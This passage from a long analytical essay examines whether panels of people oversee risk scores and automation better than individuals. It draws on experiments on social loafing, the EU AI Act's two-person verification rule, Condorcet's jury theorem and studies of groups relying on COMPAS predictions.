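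People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while each member of a pair checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, a pair covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked. The pair's advantage over a single person was not statistically significant, and most of it came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more over time, while those in pairs checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so asking panel members whether they are taking the task seriously may not reveal much about how thoroughly they check.

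### The arithmetic of a second checker

If each person catches a share *p* of the machine's errors and their misses are independent, both miss (1 − *p*)² of the errors and the pair catches 1 − (1 − *p*)². Two people who each catch half the errors catch 75% together. If each catches a quarter fewer because the other is also checking, *p* falls to 37.5% and the pair catches 61%, which is still more than the 50% that one person catches alone.

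The experiments found a smaller gain than this, or none, partly because people working alone already did most of the checking. A partner can therefore add little, while loafing still cuts each person's contribution by a quarter. Every row of the table assumes this much loafing and independent misses by the two people.

| | One person alone | Each member of a pair | The pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
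| Invented example | 50% | 37.5% | 61% |
| Rates of checking in the 2016 experiment | 78% | 59% | 83% |
| Point at which the gain disappears | 89% | 67% | 89% |

The real pairs in the 2016 experiment checked 87% of the diagnoses. The formula predicts 83% with loafing and 95% without it, so loafing seems to explain most of the missing benefit there. However, with perhaps nine pairs in the experiment, the lack of a significant gain is weak evidence that the second person added nothing.

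Two people can also miss the same errors. If they share a screen, they may both look away at the same busy moment, and if they read the same case summary, they will both miss what it leaves out. If each person catches a share *p* of errors and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is (1 − *p*)² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When each catches 37.5%, a correlation of about 0.47 lowers the pair's catch rate to 50%, no better than one person working properly. This overlap may partly explain why Skitka's pairs did no better than her solo pilots.

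A bigger group doesn't necessarily solve this. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004), who wrote about guarding nuclear sites. It shows that if each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but a large enough team does worse.

### Individual feedback and accountability

Two further experiments, in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), used a similar task that included real automation failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the two partners did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

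This is the best evidence for premise 2, because it shows that a second person *can* add something. It also suggests that the remedy could take little effort, since expecting feedback was enough to change how people worked. Expecting feedback had a similar effect in an earlier experiment, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), where it reduced loafing but did not clearly eliminate it.

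Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with professional pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never been there. A panel member's sincere statement that she checked the file is therefore weaker evidence than a record of which documents she opened.

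### Checking after somebody else

Panels often see a case only after an officer has assessed it. Cymek and Manzey studied this kind of sequence in 2022, with two people checking the quality of chemical products one after the other. After seeing that the first person made almost no mistakes, the second person checked less and less often, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), by Cymek and her co-authors, describes this experiment.

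How hard a second person checks seems to depend on how reliable the first checker is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research in which people did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and could even work harder when the partner was poor. But people in criminal justice seldom learn how a case turned out, so an officer's grades or a computed score can look more reliable than they are. A panel might therefore relax even when the first assessment is poor.

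The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students inspected images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds, then missed five defects in the fourth. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched nearly all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high.

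The students working after the robot apparently looked in the right places with less attention. This limits what a log of opened documents can prove, since someone can open every page and take in little of it. (The robot itself found 91 of the 96 defects, so the students who worked with it probably still ended up with more defects marked than those who worked alone.)

### The European two-person rule

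The EU's AI Act requires a second checker for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces at a distance. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

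The rule does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. An amending law took effect six days before that date, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems.

Because both people must confirm a match, either can stop a false one. Suppose that one person working alone would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Two people who check independently and just as carefully would let only 4% through. If each relaxes and wrongly confirms 30%, the figure rises to 9%, which is still better than one person. But if the second almost always copies the first, it approaches 30%, and the agency would have done better with one careful person. (The rule also has a cost. If each person independently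 rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair loses 19% of them.)

Much therefore depends on how agencies interpret "separately". The Act's explanatory *Recital 73* allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggests that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Article 14 does not expressly forbid the second person to see the first one's answer, so an agency might recreate the conditions of the 2022 experiment and still consider itself compliant. The findings favour hiding the first answer and giving each checker individual feedback. The agency could use the logs to provide that feedback if it occasionally inserted matches it knew to be false and told each person how many they had caught.

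This rule does not require a second person to read a risk score. For high-risk systems in general, Article 14 requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing the systems to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's training result gives some reason to think that this awareness helps prevent commission errors, though not omission errors.

### How far a case file resembles a set of gauges

Part of reviewing a case file is much like monitoring a machine. Someone has to check that the convictions behind the score belong to the right person, that the age is correct and that no pending charge is missing. These questions have definite answers in the records, so one diligent person can settle them. Five people who share this work without clearly dividing it are in much the same position as the Berlin pairs, and assigning it to one person may be safer.

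Studies of similar tasks in other fields have not found that a second person helps either. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found two people better than one at detecting errors. The nine probably include some of the experiments described above, so the review is only partly independent evidence. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs were more accurate when the two people checked independently than when they checked together. Participants were less accurate when they had to analyse and combine information than when they only had to match items. Analysing and combining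 information is closer to what a panel does with a contested case.

The resemblance ends when a panel has to decide what the facts mean. Skitka's gauges were always right, but no instrument shows whether a man will attack his former partner again. If a neighbour's report contradicts a low score, the panel has to judge how much weight to give the report. Medical diagnosis may be a better comparison, since it also involves gathering and interpreting information. *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision making process* (Kämmer, 2023) cites studies in which pairs and larger groups did better than individuals on diagnostic tasks.

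People may also loaf less on a panel than in these experiments. A housing officer who knows about an eviction can add something nobody else can, while the Berlin partners were interchangeable. Panel members can talk to one another, and they have more at stake than students earning course credits. However, the individual feedback that worked in the laboratory is harder to give when nobody learns whether a detained person would have reoffended.

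## When several judgements are better than one

A panel whose members all read the whole file carefully will still do no better than one careful reader if they all make mistakes on the same cases. Premise 3 is that panel members bring independent judgement and different information, and premise 4 is that their discussion uses what they bring. The mathematics strongly supports the value of independence. In experiments, however, people who judge a defendant from the same few facts make much the same mistakes, and groups often fail to discuss facts that only one member knows.

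### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions that the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is more than one half. He also assumed that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the odds for anybody else. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches 100%.

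If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the probability that all three or exactly two are right, and so that the majority is right, is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the three judges copy a score that is right 65% of the time. In those cases they amount to one reader of the score, so the panel's overall figure falls to the average of 78.4% and 65%, or about 72%. That is barely better than one independent judge. If they copied the score in more than about 63% of cases, one judge who ignored it would do better than all three. (Copying a score that was right 80% of the time would help them, since that beats their majority.)

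Judges who read the same documents can lose their independence without copying anything or speaking to one another. Suppose the file is a good guide in 80% of cases, where each judge is right 80% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but a majority vote of three is now right only 76% of the time. Because the group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, even an enormous panel would not get past 80%.

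In the misleading cases, a majority of three judges is right only 22% of the time, compared with 30% for one judge. A panel whose members all rely on the same file can therefore do better than one judge in most cases but worse in those where the score is wrong and the file seems to support it, which are the cases people want a panel for.

Condorcet also assumed that members are equally skilled. If one member is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right 74% of the time, so the best member would do better alone. However, an agency that doesn't track outcomes can't tell who that member is.

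### Twenty strangers and COMPAS

Dressel and Farid ran the best-known test of pooled risk judgements, and Bansak (2018) describes its design in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods*. They drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward County records and asked people online to predict whether each one would reoffend within two years. Participants saw the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. Twenty people judged each defendant without conferring. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right.

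Individuals were right 62% of the time on average, ranging from 38% to 80%. The majority judgement of 20 people was right 67.0% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time on the same defendants, a difference that is not statistically significant, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

Most of the publicity was about COMPAS, but the result is also informative about panels, because pooling added so little. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority vote of 20 independent people who are each right 62% of the time should be right about 86% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Pooling raised accuracy here by five percentage points instead of the expected 24. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) offers a clue to why the gain was so small. On average, 80% of the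 20 people gave the same answer about a defendant, whereas the figure would be under two-thirds among independent voters of that accuracy. They all had the same few facts and relied above all on the number of previous offences.

So did COMPAS, to judge by Tan and colleagues' analysis of its scores. They compared the pooled human answers with the tool's.

| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
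| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the people right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

The two were both wrong about 19% of the time, compared with about 12% if they had erred independently. Someone who always knew which to believe when they disagreed would therefore have been right about 81% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained statistical models to exploit the disagreements, but the gains were within the margin of error. Disputed defendants had similar ages and records whichever side was right. A panel that disagrees with a score may therefore have good reason to think the case uncertain, but it needs more information to know who is right.

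Agreement within a group can also mislead. Bansak treated the share of the 20 people who predicted reoffending as a probability and found the crowd overconfident. The crowd's probabilities matched actual reoffending less well than those of two statistical models using the same kind of information. A chair who treats a unanimous vote of five as near-certainty makes a similar mistake if all five members formed their view from the same page.

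Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with individuals right 64% of the time. To make the task more like real work, they then had participants predict rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants, and gave them no feedback. Participants were right 60% of the time, against 89% for COMPAS. They overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare rearrest was. These figures are for individuals, but voting can't correct an error that most of the voters share.

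Lin and colleagues also gave some participants ten more facts about each person, such as details of their work and drinking, from another risk tool's records. The participants' predictions hardly improved, whereas a statistical model ranked people better with the extra facts. This casts some doubt on premise 4, because it suggests that a panel member can hear a relevant fact and still make little use of it. Scientific American reports that researchers who worked on the original study contested the new results.

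### Facts that only one member knows

The participants in these experiments knew only what was in the summary. A multi-agency panel should do better, since the housing officer, the nurse and the police officer each know something the others don't. Research on hidden profiles examines whether group members share what they know. A hidden profile is a problem in which each member's facts favour the wrong answer, but the group's combined facts favour the right one.

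*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with seven facts in favour of option A and four in favour of option B. All three members of a group know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that nobody else knows. Each member therefore sees four facts for B and three for A, although the group as a whole has seven for A. If A is "this man is dangerous" and B is "the low score is right", a multi-agency panel ought to beat a single officer in this kind of case.

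In an experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, groups chose the strongest candidate 83% of the time, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Stasser and Titus then divided that candidate's good points among the members. The groups still had all the information between them, but they tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. What members remembered afterwards suggested that the discussion had preserved their one-sided impressions of the candidates.

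Part of the explanation is probability. If each member of a panel of five has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People are also more likely to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and colleagues tend to think better of someone who repeats information they already have.

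Later research supports the basic finding. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups that pooled more of their unique information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information a group discussed, not on how much time it spent on what everybody already knew.

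Groups can fail even when their members speak up. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they exchanged every fact, because people judge new facts in the light of the preference they started with. They also describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants who read the facts without learning what the others preferred found the right answer, compared with 28% of those who first saw the others' supposed preferences. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. A chair who opens a meeting by asking whether everyone is happy with "medium" may therefore make the group less likely to reach the right answer.

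These experiments don't show how often real panels fail, because researchers design the tasks so that the shared facts mislead. When the shared facts favour the right answer, neglecting the others does little harm. Discussion can help even in hidden profiles. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Process gains in group decision making* that groups did better than their members' average before the discussion, though not as well as they could have.

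A multi-agency panel has an advantage over a group of students because its members' roles make it fairly obvious who knows what. In earlier experiments that Nicholson and colleagues cite, groups shared more and decided better when they knew who knew what. Familiarity also seems to help. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups tried to identify the guilty suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were divided. That favours a standing panel over one that an agency assembles for each case. But the University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias* notes that groups concentrate more on shared information when they are short of time and when the question calls for judgement, and both are likely in a meeting about risk.

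### Polarisation and conformity

Group polarisation means that people who lean one way before a discussion tend to lean further that way after it. In a 1976 experiment, Myers and Kaplan had mock jurors discuss traffic cases. Discussion made the jurors more lenient when the evidence of guilt was weak and harsher when it was strong. It could likewise make a panel harsher if the panel starts from a high risk score.

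A group can be right to become more confident after discussion. Stasser and Titus give an example in which each of three members knows five facts for one option and four against it. One of the five is different for each member, so after a full discussion they all know seven facts for and four against, and they have good reason to be more confident. The extra confidence is a mistake when members count the same fact more than once. A panel could count an old conviction four times if police, probation and prison staff each bring it up and the score already includes it.

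Reviews give only partial support for group polarisation. After five decades of mixed findings, *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* covers 126 results from 33 articles and finds that groups tend to take more risk than individuals. But polarisation depends on which way a group leans at the start, so an average shift towards risk doesn't show whether a panel will exaggerate a high or a low score. It also isn't obvious which decision counts as "risky" when a panel could either release a dangerous person or jail a harmless one.

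Conformity is going along with others against one's own judgement. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time, though people working alone almost never made such mistakes. Bond and Smith reviewed 133 such experiments in 1996 and confirmed the effect, but found it had weakened in the United States since the 1950s. A nurse who disagrees with four colleagues about a man's risk has much weaker evidence than someone comparing lines, so she has more reason to doubt herself. She may be right to do so if her colleagues know things she doesn't.

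### Averaging compared with discussion

A group can combine its members' judgements without discussion, as Dressel and Farid did by counting votes. If three people put a man's risk at 20%, 40% and 60%, averaging gives 40%, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. This works only for errors that differ between people. If everybody overestimates the risk by 15 points, so does the average. Averaging also doesn't share information that only one member has, such as a neighbour's report that the others haven't read.

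The Stanford Encyclopedia describes deliberation as the sharing of sources, which gives each member more information but makes the members' judgements more alike. Five people who vote after an hour's discussion may be better informed, but their votes are no longer separate checks on one another. A group can get some of the benefits of both discussion and separate judgement if its members judge separately first and talk afterwards.

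At a Dutch forensic psychiatric hospital, a researcher, a treatment supervisor and a group leader separately rated each of 127 male patients on the HCR-20, a structured tool on which professionals rate factors in a person's past, present and likely future that bear on violence. The three then met to agree on a joint rating and a final judgement of risk. The joint rating predicted physical violence during treatment better than the ratings of any of the three groups of raters, even though it included the views of the group leaders, whose own ratings predicted worst.

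This is the most encouraging evidence for premises 3 and 4, since it involves professionals, real patients and real violence. But comparing the agreed rating with individual ones can't separate the effect of discussion from that of having three ratings instead of one. A plain average of the three might have done as well. The raters also formed their own views before the meeting, and with the HCR-20 they made the final judgement themselves, so none of them had a computed answer to defend.

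### Panels that have already seen the score

A parole board whose members all read the same dossier is roughly like the 20 strangers, though with more expertise and more information. Its members can cancel out some of each other's errors but will tend to share any errors in the dossier. A prison treatment board should in theory do somewhat better, because a psychologist and an educator see the same prisoner in different settings. MAPPA and MARAC meetings come closest to meeting the conditions if members consult their own service's records and form a view before hearing anyone else's. Even then, everyone at a MARAC may already know that an officer graded the victim as high risk, which could influence their views.

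If all members see the score before they have formed a view, it becomes one more influence they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability, and a score can have the same effect. Suppose that each member copies the score with probability *r* and otherwise judges independently, with a 70% chance of being right. When the score is wrong, a member's chance of being right is 0.7 × (1 − *r*). The last column below assumes that the score is right in 65% of cases.

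| Chance that each member copies the score | One member right when the score is wrong | Panel of three right when the score is wrong | Panel of nine right when the score is wrong | Panel of three right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 78% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 56% | 59% | 64% | 76% |
| 40% | 42% | 38% | 31% | 73% |

Once *r* passes about 29%, each member is more likely to be wrong than right about a case with a wrong score. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and larger panels do worse on these cases. Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, changes much less, so an agency that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook the problem.

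The Dane County judge deferred a little under one time in five, which gives a rough idea of a realistic value for *r*. Although that is well below 29%, three people who each deferred that often would correct only about 59% of wrong scores, compared with 56% for one of them alone and 78% for three who hadn't seen the score. Real panels would probably correct fewer, because wrongly scored cases are likely to be harder than average for people too.

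## Experiments that compare groups with individuals reading the same score

The calculations for panels that have already seen the score assume that members vote without talking. Discussion might embolden them to reject a wrong score, or it might give them reasons to accept it. The most direct test so far is *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which used COMPAS to compare individuals who read a score alone with groups that read the same score and decided together. The groups followed the score more often than the individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

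### The experiment with COMPAS

The participants were 326 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They saw eight facts about each defendant from the Broward County records, such as age, race, current charge and number of earlier offences, along with a prediction of whether the person would reoffend within two years. The prediction was "will reoffend" if the COMPAS score was 5 or more out of 10. Participants then gave their own yes-or-no prediction.

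All participants started with eight practice cases and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right about five of the eight (62.5%) and the average participant was right 63.1% of the time, so participants had no reason to think COMPAS was much better than they were. They then judged six more cases without feedback and earned a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer. In this stage, 93 people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Group members discussed each case in a chat room and could move on only when they had all chosen the same answer. The groups were meant to have three members, but 43 ended up as pairs because some people dropped out or stopped responding.

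| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Follows COMPAS when it is wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejects COMPAS when it is right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Right overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. The groups were a worse check on wrong scores than one person working alone, but they made no more mistakes overall.

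### Why more over-reliance did not mean more mistakes

COMPAS was right about 56.7% of the defendants in these six-case sets. Groups followed 76% of its correct predictions and individuals 63%. That difference of 13 points applies to 56.7% of cases, so it raised the groups' accuracy by about 7.4 points. They also followed 15 points more of the wrong predictions, which applies to the other 43.3% of cases and cost them about 6.5 points. The two nearly cancel out, leaving a gain of 0.9 points. (The measured gain was 2.5 points. Rounding, and the fact that people saw different sets of cases, could easily account for the rest.)

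If *s* is the share of cases where the score is right, the groups' extra reliance changes accuracy by 13*s* − 15(1 − *s*) points. This is zero when *s* is 15/28, or about 54%. Groups that behaved the same way would gain about 3 points over individuals with a score that was right 65% of the time, and about 7 with one that was right 80% of the time. They would lose 1 point with a score that was right half the time. These figures hold the reliance rates fixed, which is unrealistic for a very good or very bad score, because people who had seen it succeed or fail would presumably adjust how much they relied on it.

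Groups followed both correct and wrong predictions more often than individuals did, but were no better at telling them apart. For both groups and individuals, the odds of following a correct prediction were about 1.5 times the odds of following a wrong one. An agency could get much the same effect by telling a single officer to trust the score more.

Perhaps nobody could have judged these cases much better. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A majority vote of three such people, judging independently, would be right about 46% of the time. The experiment shows how groups use a score when they have little else to go on, but not how they would treat a wrong score that someone had good grounds to doubt.

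The pilot also allows a rough estimate of reliance in the strict sense. People who had not seen the prediction agreed with it 42.3% of the time, leaving 57.7% of decisions that it could have brought into line. Seeing it brought about 31% of those into line for individuals and about 53% for groups. The Dane County judge's figure was a little under one in five. (The estimate for groups borrows the individuals' starting point, because no groups in the experiment judged defendants without COMPAS.)

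### The score as a tiebreaker

The chat logs may help explain why the groups followed the score so often. A "risk analysis bot" opened every chat with the COMPAS prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members used it to back up an opinion they had reached from the defendant's record. Others argued against it, for instance because they found "will not reoffend" unbelievable for a man with so many past offences. Some groups never mentioned it.

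Groups sometimes used the prediction to settle a disagreement. In one group, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first then agreed to go along with the others. In another group, however, a member began by writing that the defendant had one prior offence, that the case "could go either way" and that the machine predicted reoffending. Another member objected that this was only a second offence and that the first had been a juvenile one, and the rest came to agree.

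Chiang and colleagues conjecture from such exchanges that groups accept the score when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member is confident that it is wrong. The examples they quote from the logs show that the score can break a tie, but the paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear how much of the extra reliance tie-breaking explains.

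A simple model suggests that the way groups combine their members' initial leanings could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose that each member initially leans towards the score as often as the people who worked alone followed it, and that members' leanings are independent. A group of three goes with its majority, and a pair follows the score unless both members lean against it. If each person has a 60% chance of leaning towards the score, a pair follows it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²) and a group of three about 65% of the time. The middle column averages the model's predictions over the 43 pairs and 49 groups of three.

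| Share of predictions followed | Individuals in the experiment | Groups in the model | Groups in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 60% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct predictions | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| Wrong predictions | 53% | 65% | 68% |

The model fits closely without assuming that being in a group makes any member trust COMPAS more. The fit may still be a coincidence, because people who read the same eight facts don't form their views independently, and members who agree more often have fewer ties to break. The model also predicts that pairs followed COMPAS far more than groups of three did, which the data could refute.

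People may use an algorithm to settle a disagreement because it doesn't belong to either side. Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, ran five studies of consumers choosing between a human and an algorithmic recommender. Consumers were less averse to the algorithm when deciding jointly, because they then cared more about neutrality, and they were more likely to use it when the partners had different goals. Choosing a product together has little in common with judging a defendant, but different goals are normal on a panel where the police want to prevent an offence and a health worker wants to keep a patient in treatment. Such a panel might find it easier to agree on the score than on either member's view.

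Evidence on mixed thinking styles doesn't fit the tiebreaker account so well. Before the main experiment, participants judged eight defendants who were nearly identical except for race and the seriousness of the charge. Chiang and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each person's predictions depended on each factor. They called a group diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposing directions. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79. Under the tiebreaker account, the diverse groups should have followed COMPAS more often, because people who disagree more should need a tiebreaker more often.

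Diversity did not detectably improve accuracy either, and diverse groups were less even-handed about race. When two defendants differed only in race, diverse groups were markedly less likely to predict that the Black defendant would reoffend, whereas the other groups treated the two much alike. Thirteen groups is a very small sample, and the definition of diversity makes it easier for a pair to qualify than for a group of three, in which all three pairings have to clash. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this analysis. It is weak evidence that a chair can correct over-reliance by choosing members who think differently.

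### Confidence, credit and race

Individuals were less confident in their answers when they disagreed with COMPAS, while groups showed no similar drop. Groups rejected fewer wrong predictions than individuals did, but when they rejected one, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. This difference is barely statistically significant, but if it is real, it could matter in an office where staff must justify overriding a score in writing.

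After learning the outcomes, participants used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame for each answer between themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. For correct answers, people who had worked alone gave themselves 10% more than an equal share and COMPAS 11% less. Group members gave themselves 1% more and COMPAS 4% less, so they felt a little less ownership of their successes. For wrong answers, individuals and group members did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or COMPAS, so the experiment provides no sign that groups shifted blame onto it.

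The most encouraging result is that groups were almost as accurate for Black defendants as for White ones. Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants and about 62% of White ones, a gap of 14 points, while groups were right about 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of 1.8 points. The gap narrowed mostly because groups did better on Black defendants, and partly because they did worse on White ones. This is surprising because groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black non-reoffenders in the set and 11.1% of the White ones. Groups may have applied COMPAS more evenly. Individuals followed it about ten points less often for Black defendants than for White ones, whether or not it predicted reoffending, but groups and individuals did not differ significantly on this measure.

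Even when predictions are equally accurate for Black and White defendants, the types of error can differ. Groups still wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White ones. The gap was 12 points for groups and 19 points for individuals, again not a significant difference. The accuracy gap was the only one of the experiment's three main fairness measures that differed significantly between groups and individuals. That difference had a p-value of 0.028, which would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 after a standard correction for three comparisons. The result justifies repeating the experiment but is too weak to support recommending panels as a remedy for racial bias.

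### How far the result reaches

The random assignment was imperfect. Some people assigned to a group waited more than five minutes without finding partners, and 22 of them joined the individual arm instead, making up almost a quarter of it. If these 22 trusted machines unusually little, they could have made individuals look more independent than they are. But to erase the difference in overall reliance, they would have had to follow COMPAS only about 18% of the time while the other 71 individuals followed it as often as the groups did. The two arms also behaved alike in the practice cases, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the result.

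A more serious limit for multi-agency work is that every member read the same eight facts. The main argument for bringing several services together is that each may know something the others don't, such as what the defendant's landlord said or that he had stopped taking his medication. The experiment didn't test this benefit. Its results apply better to a panel whose members all receive one summary with a score at the top, although those members would still have more than eight facts and would know each other better than people who had discussed six cases in a chat room.

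The participants were also lay people who did not know each other. Online workers lose money if they argue for ten minutes over a 40-cent bonus, so they have a reason to defer to the machine and finish sooner. Professionals have reputations to protect and may treat a machine differently in front of colleagues. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), ten pairs of English teachers in China ranked pupils' essays with an AI member that could ask questions and had an equal vote, though a hidden operator controlled when it spoke. The teachers thought the AI made the decision more objective, but it remained secondary because it couldn't follow the discussion or build on what they said. No teachers worked alone with the AI for comparison. The paper also cites an early experiment by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations swayed groups of students whether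 or not the recommendations were true.

The procedure probably pushed groups towards the score, because members saw it before they had formed a view and the rules required them to agree with each other. Other experiments that change one or both of these conditions have quite different results.

### People who answer before they see the advice

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 128 pairs of online participants plan trips by choosing the best of ten routes. Each person first chose alone, then discussed the choice with a partner by chat. An AI system then recommended a route, and the pair agreed on a final answer. Each pair did three tasks, and the AI's advice was wrong in one of them. The tasks varied in how many constraints the pair had to consider and in whether they got exact facts, such as the traffic on a road, or only ranges and probabilities.

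With exact facts, individuals' first answers were right 87% of the time and the pairs' final answers 91% of the time. The pairs took the AI's route 65% of the time. Since the AI was right two times in three, the 91% and 65% figures imply that the pairs followed at most about 11% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 68% for the groups that judged defendants. Pairs evidently can be very good at rejecting wrong advice when they can check it against facts.

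With uncertain facts, first answers were right 45% of the time and final answers 51%. The pairs would have been right 67% of the time if they had always followed the AI, but they took its route in only 43% of tasks, so they must have rejected at least 36% of its correct recommendations. They relied on the AI too little in the conditions that most resemble a risk assessment. They may have been slow to give up an answer they had already committed to. Having ten routes to choose from may also have mattered, because the AI can't break a tie between two people if it recommends a route that neither prefers.

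Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not have individuals make a final choice with the AI's help, so their study can't show whether pairs relied on it more or less than one person would. It also can't separate the benefit of the AI's advice from the benefit of talking to a partner, because participants did both between their first and final answers.

Schultze et al. (2019) directly compared how pairs and individuals use outside advice in general. In their study, 303 pairs and 194 individuals made a judgement and then received another person's opinion. They set out to replicate a finding that pairs heed such advice less than individuals do because they feel more confident in their initial judgement. Some of this difference is reasonable, because if all the opinions are independent and equally good, an individual should give the outside opinion half the weight and a pair should give it a third. Schultze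 et al. propose that pairs understand this but fail to notice when their own two opinions are not independent. Panel members who have all read the same police summary could make the same mistake.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, compared groups and individuals who had the same machine advice, and their results disagree with those from the COMPAS experiment. In their study, 46 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles in person. Of the students, 22 worked alone and the rest worked in groups of four. (The paper reports six groups, though some of its figures imply seven.) Everyone first answered alone, and then a simulated chatbot gave an answer with an explanation. The chatbot was right about the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong about six of the last ten.

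Individuals with the chatbot were right 69% of the time, barely better than the chatbot's 68%. Groups that saw its advice before their discussion reached 79%, and groups that discussed the puzzle first reached 75%. Groups were also less prone than individuals to automation bias, measured as giving up a correct first answer for the chatbot's wrong one. The groups that talked first gave up correct answers least often, but they were also more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot had offered a right one, much the same trade-off as in Delft.

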